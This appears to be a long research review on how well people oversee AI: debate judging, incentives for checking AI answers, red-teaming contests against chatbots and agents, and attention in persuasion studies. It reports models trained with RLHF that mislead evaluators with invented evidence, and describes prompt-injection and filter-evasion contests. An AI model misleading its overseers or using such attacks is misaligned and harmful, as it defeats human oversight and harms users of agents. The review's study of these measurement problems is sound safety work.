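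Some of these rules conflict. Requiring a choice prevents judges from abstaining, but researchers then can't distinguish a guess from a considered verdict. Asking for a probability avoids this if judges report it honestly. The logarithmic score used by Michael and colleagues encourages honesty because a confident wrong answer lowers a judge's score far more than an uncertain one. But their penalty for long debates, which stopped judges from prolonging them, also rewarded judges for deciding before hearing a rebuttal.

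Searching for the source is the hardest shortcut to prevent. The science fiction stories are in the public domain, so a judge could find one by searching for a quoted sentence. The detective stories and their solutions are online too. The results suggest that few judges searched for them. If many had, judges would have been nearly as accurate in consultancies as in debates, since the story gives the answer in both cases. Accuracy in the detective experiment would also have been well above 51%.

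Relying on quotations can be a good way to judge. In a survey by Khan and colleagues, 13 of 16 judges said they mostly relied on quotations. The researchers also found that an AI judge that saw only the quotations was more accurate than one that saw the arguments as well. A debater can invent a persuasive argument for the wrong answer, but it can quote only what is in the story. Quotations gave less protection in the COVID-19 debates, because the AIs could cite real misinformation websites.

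Length is a less reliable guide. Several judges surveyed by Parrish and colleagues said they chose the more detailed answer. In the detective experiment, making one side wordier moved verdicts towards it by an estimated 11.1 points, although the interval ran from −0.8 to 22.3. Word limits protect an experiment from this preference, but they also hide how much it would matter if an AI could write without a limit.

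### Is motivation what makes debate work?

The table compares the main results. For the first study, abstentions count as answers that were not right.

| Study | Judges | Incentive or selection | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, original bonus | 16 screened freelancers | Bonus or deduction for each answer | 72% | 75% with story and extracts only |
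| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Drawn from 19 debaters and researchers | Leaderboard and feedback | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Same group | Same | 78% | 80% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 trained annotators | Selected for agreement and explanations | 88% | 78% with consultancy |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 Prolific users, 51 of them in debates | Selected for thoughtful answers | 70% | 60% with consultancy |
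| Liu and colleagues | 369 Prolific users | 50-cent bonus | 51% | No consultancy |

The results only partly fit the idea that debate works because judges are motivated. The two groups with the most training were the most accurate, and debate helped both of them. But debate did not help the freelancers, who had passed two rounds of selection and could lose money by being careless. And the university debaters did no better with debate than with consultancy when GPT-4 was arguing, although their motivation had not changed.

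The GPT-4 result is weak evidence by itself. With 87 debates and 76 consultancies, the 95% interval for the difference is about −15 to +10 points, so debate could have helped as much as it did with human debaters. Still, Michael and colleagues had good reason to blame the debater. GPT-4 kept reusing the same quotations, and as a consultant it defended wrong answers so poorly that judges were more accurate when it was lying than when it was honest.

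The comparison condition may matter more than the choice of judges. A consultancy is easy to beat because nobody contradicts a consultant who defends a wrong answer. The freelancers' comparison condition gave them the story and extracts chosen for both answers, with no misleading arguments. The result for the AI judge that did better with quotations alone suggests that this condition is much harder to beat. If people are like that AI judge, the judges trained by Khan and colleagues might also have done as well without the arguments, and the freelancers might have done better with debate than with a consultancy.

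Michael and colleagues suggest two further reasons for the difference. Their debaters had to be ready for another round at any time, which discouraged claims that an opponent could refute, while the freelancers saw a single round of counter-arguments. Their judges could also ask questions, but this looks less important now, since Khan and colleagues found that questions made no difference.

Parrish and colleagues came closest to testing incentives directly when they changed the bonus scheme. Stronger incentives to abstain made judges more cautious, but arguments did not significantly improve accuracy under either scheme. The test was small, covered only one kind of incentive, and used judges who had already worked under the original scheme. A proper test would randomly assign people from one pool to a low or high bonus for accuracy, and to debate, consultancy or quotations alone. If debate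 works because judges are motivated, its advantage should grow with the bonus.

Trained judges seem better at knowing when they are right. When Khan and colleagues excluded debate verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. In the detective experiment, judges who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, and people with experience of judging debates did no better than others. The tasks differ too much to attribute the whole difference to training. But discarding uncertain verdicts would have improved a developer's data in Khan and colleagues' experiment and not in the detective experiment.

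## Incentives and effort when people check AI answers

In many experiments, a person sees one AI's answer and accepts, rejects or rates it. Nobody argues for the other side, so the person will notice a mistake only by checking. Researchers call it over-reliance when people accept wrong answers they would have avoided by using their own judgment. This can come from misplaced trust, but it can also be a sensible response to pay that doesn't reward checking.

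### What researchers pay for

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers, published up to November 2023, in which crowdworkers made decisions with help from an AI. Of these, 83 mentioned a base payment, 52 a bonus and 47 both. Most bonuses depended on performance, usually accuracy. In one study, participants earned $1 for finishing and another $5 if they were right more than 65% of the time. In another, participants earned $1 if one of their answers, picked at random, was correct.

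Only 36 papers gave a purpose for their incentives, usually to make the experiment more like a real decision, for instance by simulating high stakes or encouraging people to pay attention. Researchers rarely explained how they had chosen the amounts. Just 12 papers discussed how incentives might have affected the results, five discussed how participants learned about the scheme, and eight didn't mention incentives. Readers of those papers often can't tell whether participants relied on the AI because they trusted it or because they had too little incentive to check. The few papers that varied pay on purpose reported conflicting results. One found that rewards affected over-reliance, while another found that the amount at stake did not affect people's trust in a model.

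Kaur and colleagues propose five steps for designing incentives:

1. Decide what behavior the payment should encourage.
2. Set a fair base pay.
3. Decide whether to add a bonus, how large it should be and what it should reward.
4. Ask participants whether the pay seemed fair and motivating.
5. Consider how the scheme may have affected the results.

The first step is hard because a bonus can change the behavior a study is trying to measure. Kaur and colleagues apply their steps to an experiment on planning trips with an AI, and consider paying participants extra for right answers when the AI is wrong. They decide against it because the original researchers wanted to know how much people rely on AI when they aren't paid to doubt it.

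### How each scheme can be gamed

Suppose an AI's answers are right 80% of the time. A rater who checks each answer takes 60 seconds per answer and judges both right and wrong answers correctly 90% of the time. A rater who accepts everything takes 10 seconds per answer and is correct 80% of the time. The table shows each rater's expected pay per answer in cents.

| Scheme | Checks every answer | Accepts every answer | Gain from checking |
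|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 20 cents | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 cents, plus 10 if correct | 19 | 18 | 1 |
| 10 cents, plus 10 if correct, minus 10 if wrong | 18 | 16 | 2 |
| 10 cents, plus 10 for matching the majority, when most raters accept everything | 17.4 | 20 | −2.6 |

At Prolific's minimum rate of $8 an hour, the 50 seconds saved by not checking are worth about 11 cents, so checking doesn't pay under any of these schemes. If there is always another answer to rate, accepting everything earns five to seven times as much per minute as checking. A bonus for correct ratings would have to reach about $1.11 per answer to make checking worthwhile. Adding an equal penalty for errors would halve this to about 56 cents, because avoiding an error would then be worth twice as much.

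Participants can game each scheme in other ways. A bonus for correct ratings gives them a reason to ask a chatbot for the answer. A penalty for wrong ratings gives them a reason to choose "not sure" whenever that option carries no penalty, as some debate experiments found.

When a question has no known answer, a bonus for matching the majority rewards raters for guessing what other people will say. In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025), students argued for their own or the opposite side of a political issue and then judged other students' arguments. An eighth of their total compensation depended on correctly assessing who was only pretending to hold a view and who had argued better. Whether someone was pretending is a matter of fact, but who argued better is a matter of opinion, so a "correct" assessment of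 that has to mean agreeing with someone else. A student who expects most classmates to favor one side of an abortion law could do well by choosing that side's argument, even if the other was better.

If a bonus depends on agreeing with most other raters, a person who notices a confidently stated mistake loses the bonus when most of the others accept it. This probably mattered little to Gamba and colleagues, who mainly wanted to know whether arguing changed the arguers' own attitudes. It would matter more to a developer paying people to rate AI answers.

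### Over-reliance as saved effort

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express the choice between accepting and checking as a formula. Let P_AI be the AI's chance of being right and P_H the person's chance when working alone. A right answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and working alone takes effort worth λ. Accepting the AI's answer pays at least as well when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

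In the example with a penalty, λ is about 11 cents and γ and β are 10 cents each. Someone who is right 90% of the time would then do best by accepting the answers of an AI that is right only 35% of the time. People may therefore over-rely on an AI even if they know exactly how accurate it is. Holstein and colleagues propose an extra bonus, θ, for people who solve the problem correctly themselves. The incentive to accept a less accurate AI disappears when

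θ = λ / P_H

or about 12 cents in this example.

They tested the idea on 180 Prolific users, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one, participants saw the AI's label and confidence, then either accepted the label or chose one from a grid of 16. The three schemes had the same maximum payout of £1.80.

| Result | 6p if right | 3p if right, plus 3p if solved alone | 3p if right, plus 6p if solved alone when the AI was unsure |
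|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's label | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve it, then gave the AI's label | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy on images where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

The fixed 3p bonus was easy to game. A participant who agreed with the AI could click to solve the problem alone, choose the same label and double the payment. Some participants told the researchers they had done this. The 45.4% figure probably overstates the gaming, since people who looked carefully at an image would often have agreed with the AI anyway. But this group also got through the most images, which suggests the bonus wasn't making people think longer.

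The targeted bonus seems to have improved accuracy where the AI was weak, but the evidence is less certain than the reported p-value of below 0.001 suggests. The gain of 7.4 percentage points was a quarter of a standard deviation. With 60 people in each group, a simple comparison gives

t ≈ 0.25 × √(60 / 2) ≈ 1.4

which is not statistically significant. Holstein and colleagues gave more weight to participants who completed more images, and their analysis may have treated those weights as extra observations. They also excluded people who twice failed a check on the payment rules, after assigning them to a scheme. The targeted scheme had the most complicated rules, so that group could have lost more of its careless members. The drop in reliance is too large for either problem to explain easily. Paying people to work alone therefore made them accept the AI's label less often, but it is unclear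 whether it made them more accurate.

### Higher stakes

Raising the stakes for everyone is simpler than targeting a bonus. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) describes the usual expectation that people with more to lose will take longer, trust the AI less, follow fewer of its mistakes and be more accurate.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants asked for the AI's advice less often when money depended on their answers. In a later experiment with a clear incentive on every question, they also declined to answer more often, whether or not advice was available. Incentives improved accuracy in that experiment only when people could use the AI, which suggests that the money made them more careful about its advice rather than better at the questions. But in the earlier experiment, access to the AI lowered accuracy whether or not money was at stake.

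### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Researchers can also change the procedure instead of the pay. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) studied cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people must think before they can rely on an AI. For example, they might have to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) studied the effort of checking an AI's explanation. People have little reason to check an explanation if doing so takes as much work as solving the problem. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites both studies as evidence that over-reliance is often a rational trade-off and that making people think first can reduce it.

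Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a related idea on a real oversight task. Prolific users and an AI fact-checker each checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The AI searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of human raters. Using the human vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

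The researchers then showed different groups different parts of the AI's work. On the difficult sentences, people who saw only its search results and selected quotations did better than unassisted people when the AI's verdict was right (79.3% compared with 71.3%). When the verdict was wrong, they did about as well as unassisted people (64.0% compared with 61.5%). People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 84% to 86% when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong.

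Reduced effort is a plausible explanation, because raters can copy a verdict without reading the evidence but must decide for themselves what quotations show. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could remove the benefit of having a person check. When Jain and colleagues used a majority vote of people who had seen the quotations, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

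Another group saw two versions of the AI's work that argued for opposite verdicts, much like a one-round debate. They were about as accurate as unassisted people, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that these raters may have ignored the material. If so, their lack of over-reliance was not a sign of careful judgment.

In a later round, quotations no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it. Unassisted raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. Jain and colleagues attribute this improvement to practice, but the raters may also have been trying harder. They rated about 25 sentences an hour in the first round and 13 in the later one, although the second figure includes some groups with AI help.

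### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

Effort is especially important in interpreting *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model to produce answers that people rate highly. Developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, because asking people about every answer would be too expensive. Like debate, RLHF can reward answers that only look right.

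Wen and colleagues compared models before and after this training. In a reading task, evaluators saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and an AI's argument for one of them. In a programming task, they decided whether an AI's program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. The two reading columns in the table are for different reward models, one trained on judgments from the reading task and the other on general ratings of chatbots.

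| Result, before and after training | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong AI answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the AI's accuracy, but evaluators approved of its answers more often. Most evaluators made more errors after the AI's training (between 71% and 90%, depending on the column).

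One objection is that the evaluators had too little time to check. They had three minutes for each reading question, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,750 words), which would take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The questions were within human ability, since the correct answers came from groups of people who had no time limit. Programmers had ten minutes per program.

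The evaluators may also have had too little incentive to check carefully. In the reading task, they earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one, so guessing at random would have earned them $2.25 on average. Before the model was trained with the task-specific reward, they were right 57.1% of the time and earned about $2.36 for three minutes of work, only 11 cents more than they would have earned by guessing.

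Programmers had more to gain from being right, but their pay scheme rewarded overconfidence. They earned $9 for a correct judgment made with full confidence, $1 for a wrong one made with full confidence, and $2 for saying they were unsure. A programmer who was guessing could average $5 by claiming full confidence. Programmers do not seem to have exploited this much, since the training mainly increased the number of wrong programs they accepted with 75% confidence.

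Wen and colleagues had also screened their evaluators. They hired 45 people on Upwork for the reading task, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and kept 35 after a training phase. They removed people with very low accuracy, especially those who blindly agreed with the AI. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20 students after removing people who were careless or submitted answers that looked like ChatGPT's.

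Wen and colleagues compared how long people spent checking the AI's work before and after its training, to see whether they had made less effort after it. Readers used the full three minutes in both cases, so they weren't rushing to finish. But because everyone reached the limit, their times can't be used to detect a difference in effort. The programming data are more informative. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but still made more mistakes.

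Random guessing doesn't explain the results either, because it would make evaluators wrong about half the time both before and after training, and 58.5% is worse than that. The arguments seem to have misled people. After training, the AI was better at inventing evidence, choosing misleading quotations and keeping its arguments consistent. Its wrong programs more often passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write.

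A further experiment supports this explanation. When Wen and colleagues trained models to give correct answers instead of answers that the reward model scored highly, the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose much less. Time pressure alone therefore doesn't explain the larger increase, although it may have made people easier to mislead.

The paper defends its time limits on the grounds that real feedback is often worse. Companies use ratings from anonymous, untrained people who may spend only a minute on each one. This is a good reason to study hurried evaluators, but it doesn't show that careful ones would be misled as often. Researchers could test this by giving people either three or 30 minutes to check the same answers, with either a small or a large bonus for accuracy. If the extra errors disappeared with more time and larger bonuses, developers could fix much of the problem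 by paying for slower checking.

Later work also questions how the AI was trained. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the reward models in the reading task never saw the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding convincing but not for being right. The AI saw extracts so short that 86% to 88% of them lacked the information needed to answer the question, so it had little chance to learn to be accurate but could still learn to be persuasive.

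In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, an earlier version of the critique, Wen's team said they had deliberately hidden the passage from the reward model. They argued that people with limited time cannot check a long article for every answer, so a realistic reward model should not be able to either. This argument is less convincing for their own evaluators, who could search the passage for three minutes.

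Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with the full passages and a newer language model. The AI's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed at about 50%. They did not repeat the human evaluations or test the other reward model. Their results therefore cast doubt on whether ordinary training produces such misleading answers, but not on the finding that Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted most of the trained AI's wrong answers in the reading task.

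## Red-teaming by paid workers and contestants

A person can check an AI's answers well just by reading carefully, but a red-teamer also has to be inventive enough to find weaknesses the developer hasn't thought of. Someone could follow every instruction and work for hours but contribute almost nothing by trying the same idea hundreds of times, and attention checks wouldn't detect this. Low effort in red-teaming takes the form of repeated, trivial or copied attempts, which make the model look safer than it is when they fail.

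### An early campaign with paid workers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the first large red-teaming campaigns with a detailed public record. Researchers at Anthropic recruited 307 people from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork, who made 38,961 attempts to get a chatbot to say something harmful. Each worker talked to a randomly chosen model without knowing which one it was, usually for one to four turns. Workers chose their own topics and decided for themselves what counted as harmful.

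Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations and could complete at least two sets an hour. Because the fee was fixed, working faster increased hourly pay. Someone who finished a set in ten minutes instead of thirty would have earned $45 to $57 an hour instead of $15 to $19. Some workers reused templates, such as a request with two blanks that they could keep filling in without considering whether the attempts were useful. Ganguli and colleagues attribute these templates to the incentive to complete as many tasks as possible.

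About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attempts, averaging over 600 each, while the others averaged about 28. Some workers were also much better than others at getting harmful replies. The researchers' main comparisons between models still held after they adjusted for these differences.

Adjusting for who made the attempts can't make up for attacks that nobody tried. The workers made tens of thousands of attempts, but these left obvious gaps. In their own informal tests, the researchers found a successful type of attack that was missing from the workers' data. They also saw no attempts in that data to get harmful code, although the models' training data included code.

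Workers rated their own success from 0 to 4 and reported succeeding about 35% of the time. A second measure came from a model trained on workers' choices between more and less harmful replies. Among chatbots trained with RLHF, larger models were harder to attack by this second measure, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

Three reviewers then rated each of 1,000 conversations. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.32 for the original worker and the reviewers together, and 0.49 when the researchers reduced each rating to success or failure. Among the reviewers alone, it was 0.55. A worker's claim of success is therefore fairly weak evidence, even if the worker was honest. Some disagreement may also come from a lack of expertise, since judging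 whether dangerous instructions would work can require specialist knowledge.

### Measuring minutes per success

When successful attacks are rare, their number means little unless we know how hard people tried. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured effort by time. They trained a filter to block story continuations in which a character gets hurt, then paid contractors to write passages that contained an injury but got past the filter.

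time per success = total time spent / number of successes

Contractors took an average of 20 minutes per successful attack on the original filter (95% confidence interval 16 to 24) and 44 minutes (31 to 67) after the researchers trained the filter on earlier attacks. When contractors had software that suggested wording changes, they took 13 minutes against the original filter and 26 against the retrained one.

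These times depend on the contractors as well as the filter, since a distracted contractor would make any filter look stronger. In their main test with the software, Ziegler and colleagues assigned each contractor a random filter every working day without telling them which one. If contractors were equally distracted with every filter, the times would all be too long, but the ratio between them would still be right. Two other contractors checked whether each passage contained an injury, and a third settled disagreements.

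The contractors mostly found borderline cases, especially against the stronger filters. Researchers using the same software found more serious failures, partly because they searched differently. The 26 minutes it took to find an ambiguous injury is therefore a poor guide to how long it would take to find an obvious one.

It's also unclear how far the improvement extended beyond attacks like the contractors'. The original and final filters each missed two of 2,447 injurious passages from an ordinary sample. These counts are too small to show whether the final filter was better on such passages.

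### What prizes reward

Competitions pay for successes, so entrants gain nothing by rushing through attempts that fail. But prizes can encourage entrants to reuse one successful idea as often as the rules allow.

Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* offered $171,800 in March and April 2025 for attacks on AI agents, which can take actions such as making purchases or looking up records. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and over 62,000 of the attempts succeeded.

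The main leaderboard counted one success per person for each combination of model and target behavior, so an idea that worked on ten models could earn ten points. Ties went to the fastest entrant, which favored reusing an idea over looking for a new one. Gray Swan reports that one entrant tied for first with 924 successes but came fourth on speed. A further $45,000 went to entrants in proportion to their successes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* later identified groups of nearly identical attacks, each of which had worked for at least five behaviors.

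Other rules can discourage experimentation. The *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* from GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, doesn't penalize failed attempts directly, but it breaks ties in favor of the entrant with the higher success rate. This gives entrants a reason to submit only attacks that seem likely to work.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which effort was again uneven. The 50 most active of the 464 entrants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Entrants competed for a $40,000 prize pool by hiding malicious instructions in material that an agent would read. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

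Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates. They knew some people had tried a single strategy many times, but kept those attempts because they saw no clearly correct way to remove them. They found five families of similar attacks that each worked in at least three scenarios. Four of the families each came from a single person, and the largest family worked in 21 of 41 scenarios.

### Satisfying the grader without causing harm

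Large contests need automatic graders, which may not classify harm as the organizers intended. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight graders the same 1,040 replies from two models. The measured attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the grader and model, while a human annotator put it at 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3.

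The choice of grader could change which model looked safer. Llama-2 looked more vulnerable under one grader (4.4%, compared with 1.9% for Llama-3), and Llama-3 looked more vulnerable under another (7.7%, compared with 3.5% for Llama-2). Only the second difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The second grader had often flagged refusals, apparently because they mentioned bombs or weapons. A third grader counted every reply without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, so an obvious joke could count.

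Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. This supports the argument in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) that many comparisons involve success rates that don't measure the same thing.

Gray Swan's 2025 contest let entrants appeal to human experts. Appeals can correct a grader that wrongly rejects an attack, but entrants have no reason to appeal against an undeserved success. When the researchers later built a test set from the entries, they first applied a stricter automatic judge. In most scenarios of the contest studied by Dziemian and colleagues, a program verified that the agent had taken the harmful action. This more objective check is harder to satisfy without causing the intended failure, but a program can't check as easily whether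 a piece of writing is harmful.

Entrants in the African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge, held on the data science platform Zindi in spring 2026, submitted the model's reply along with their attack, so they could make up the reply. In the discussion below *Scoring Update* (2026), by the Zindi organizer meganomaly, one entrant reported testing the grader with a made-up reply, which passed. Another complained that genuine successes had scored zero.

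Four days after the contest opened, the update introduced checks on whether replies were authentic, stopped duplicates from raising scores and rescored all the entries. Near the end, meganomaly's *Feedback on Final Evaluation* (2026) said that scores would count each person's two best submissions instead of the total across all of them. The final evaluation counted only each person's best submission.

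According to meganomaly's *Final Scores Are Live* (2026), the organizers also retested the attacks under controlled conditions. Of the 42,329 attacks they received, 4,216 (10%) ended up in the final collection. The organizers also removed incomplete entries and near-duplicates, so the other 90% were not all fake or harmless. Still, the original total was a poor measure of how many useful attacks people had found.

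Rule changes can also narrow the search. A winner of a contest at the DEF CON hacker conference recalls in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* that organizers began requiring entries in English on the second day because judges had trouble grading Japanese and Korean. The language of an attack can make a large difference. In an example from *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026), published by Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, getting protected information from a model took 1.09 hours and 58 techniques in English, while the first attempt in Khmer worked immediately.

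### A thousand ideas or one idea a thousand times

Suppose two teams each make 1,000 attempts against a model. One tries 1,000 independent ideas, drawn at random from those red-teamers might think of, and the other tries 1,000 small variations on one idea. The same number of successes would mean different things for the two teams.

| Successes | 1,000 independent ideas | 1,000 variants of one idea |
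|---|---|---|
| 0 | Probably fewer than 0.3% of such ideas work | This idea rarely or never works |
| 10 | About 1% of such ideas work (95% interval 0.5% to 1.8%) | This idea works about 1% of the time |
| 500 | About half of such ideas work | This idea works about half the time, and one fix might stop it |

A red team that tries only one idea learns almost nothing about other attacks, whatever its score. Its repeated attempts make the model look safer than it is if the idea fails, and can make a single flaw look like hundreds if it works.

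Real campaigns fall between these extremes. If people try m variants of each idea, and ρ is the correlation between the results of variants of the same idea, then n attempts are worth roughly

effective number of attempts = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 50 ideas, 20 variants of each and a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 attempts carry about as much information as 95 independent ones.

The same formula applies to attempts by one person. In the contest studied by Dziemian and colleagues, the 50 most active people averaged almost 4,800 attempts each. If results from the same person had a correlation of 0.02, each person's attempts would provide about as much information as 50 independent ones. The paper gives a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for the success rate against agents using tools. This interval is so narrow that it seems to have been calculated as if every attempt were independent, so the true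 uncertainty is probably much larger.

Repeated attempts still help measure how reliably a known attack works. The DEF CON organizers added a prize tier for serious flaws that entrants had demonstrated with hundreds of samples.

### Rewarding new ideas

Organizers can reward variety directly. In the Zindi contest, diversity made up 20% of the final score, alongside quality (55%), reproducibility (15%) and effort (10%). Software compared the meaning of attacks to find near-copies, and entrants scored better if they covered several languages, types of attack and kinds of harm. An entrant could still score well on diversity by translating one idea into several languages. A translation sometimes reveals a new weakness, as the Khmer example shows, but it may also just repeat the same attack in different words.

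Contests can also pay for novelty. Gray Swan's 2025 contest offered separate prizes for harmless requests that a model wrongly refused. Each person's entries for these prizes had to be "meaningfully distinct" across all models and behaviors, a stricter rule than the one for attacks. Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* describes a smaller contest with four $250 prizes for attacks that impressed a panel of judges. Human judges are better than fixed rules for identifying original ideas, but they can't read a million attempts.

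Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) announced a second round whose defenses included a blocklist based on earlier submissions. The blocklist makes copying less useful without requiring anyone to judge originality, although entrants may get around it by making small changes to a copied submission.

Logs of time spent and techniques tried help readers interpret a failure to break the model. A model that withstood 58 different techniques has passed a harder test than one that withstood 58 rewordings of the same request. But time spent measures effort no better here than in other studies.

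Researchers can also test whether red-teamers are skilled enough by giving them a model with a known weakness. If most of them miss it, their failure to break another model is weak evidence that the other model is secure. Comparing results across models can also help. The entrants studied by Dziemian and colleagues broke Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main contest, but broke Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13. The organizers hid the models' names, and most models faced a similar number of people (130 to 160), so lazy or unskilled attackers are unlikely to be the only reason Claude was broken in fewer scenarios.

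### What few successes can support

A low success rate can be good evidence that one model is harder to break than another, if similar people attack both with similar effort and the same grader judges the results. It is much weaker evidence that a model is safe. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate in that contest, at 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts. If each new attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, someone who made 500 attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

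chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − 0.005)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92

A particular attacker's true chance of success could be much lower or higher, because it depends on having the right idea. Someone who copies a good idea may succeed immediately, even if others have tried a bad one 500 times without success. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 also worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, so even a few successes can include unusually powerful attacks.

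Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single message, because entrants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers would usually know less, but they could adapt their attack over several messages, which the contest didn't allow. The organizers had also switched off some companies' extra safety filters. The rates therefore can't be used to calculate how often attacks succeed in everyday use.

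A single successful attack is stronger evidence than a single failed one, because it shows that an attack is possible. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), emphasizes that entrants broke every model at least once. Successes still need checking, because some attacks in the contest failed when researchers repeated them on the same model.

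A low rate also goes out of date as people invent new attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of this contest between late 2025 and August 2026. A model that did well in an early round has been tested only against the attacks entrants had thought of by then.

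## How much attention voters and overseers pay outside experiments

Researchers can make participants pay attention or let them be as distracted as they would be at home. The choice affects what a study measures, and there are good arguments for both.

The main argument for requiring attention is that a study may otherwise fail to test what it was designed to test. If judges skip the rebuttals and then name the wrong suspect, the experiment shows little about whether debate can expose a lie. A developer that wants careful judges can also hire, train and pay them, as Irving and Askell proposed.

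The argument against forcing participants to pay attention is that nobody can require voters to read a campaign's messages. A company can tell its staff to approve every action an AI takes, but it can't make them think about each one. Forced attention may even favor a method that works poorly outside the study. A long, detailed message could be the most persuasive in a paid study and the least persuasive on a phone, where many people stop after the first line.

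These arguments concern two different quantities, the effect on people who engage and the effect on everyone. If people who don't engage are unaffected,

average effect on everyone = share who engage × average effect on those who engage

If an AI moves opinions by 10 points among the 5% of people who would chat with it, the average effect across the whole population is 0.5 points. An experiment with paid participants estimates something like the 10-point effect, although people who would talk to a political chatbot without pay may be easier or harder to persuade than Prolific users.

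A study that overestimates how persuasive AI is makes people too worried about AI, while a study that overestimates how well humans oversee it makes them too confident.

### How many people start a conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this limit in both of their large studies of persuasion. In 2025, they called people's willingness to hold such conversations voluntarily a "critical bottleneck". In 2026, they wrote that their 14-minute chats would be hard to reproduce without paying people.

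In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to measure both how persuasive chatbots are and how many people would talk to one. Their survey experiments, which required exposure, found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign ads. They then bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. The first ad reached 14,523 accounts and led to 650 clicks, but only 55 people wrote anything to the chatbot.

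A second ad offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 wrote at least two. In 59% of the conversations that opened, the user wrote nothing after the chatbot's greeting.

Political campaigns have had similar response rates with text messages. Before a state Supreme Court election in April 2026, an AI assistant texted more than 1.1 million Wisconsin voters in support of one candidate. The group behind it said over 10,000 responded, as reported in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at Vector Political, which sells AI texting, put the response rate higher, at about 5% to 10%, and said 10% to 20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts.

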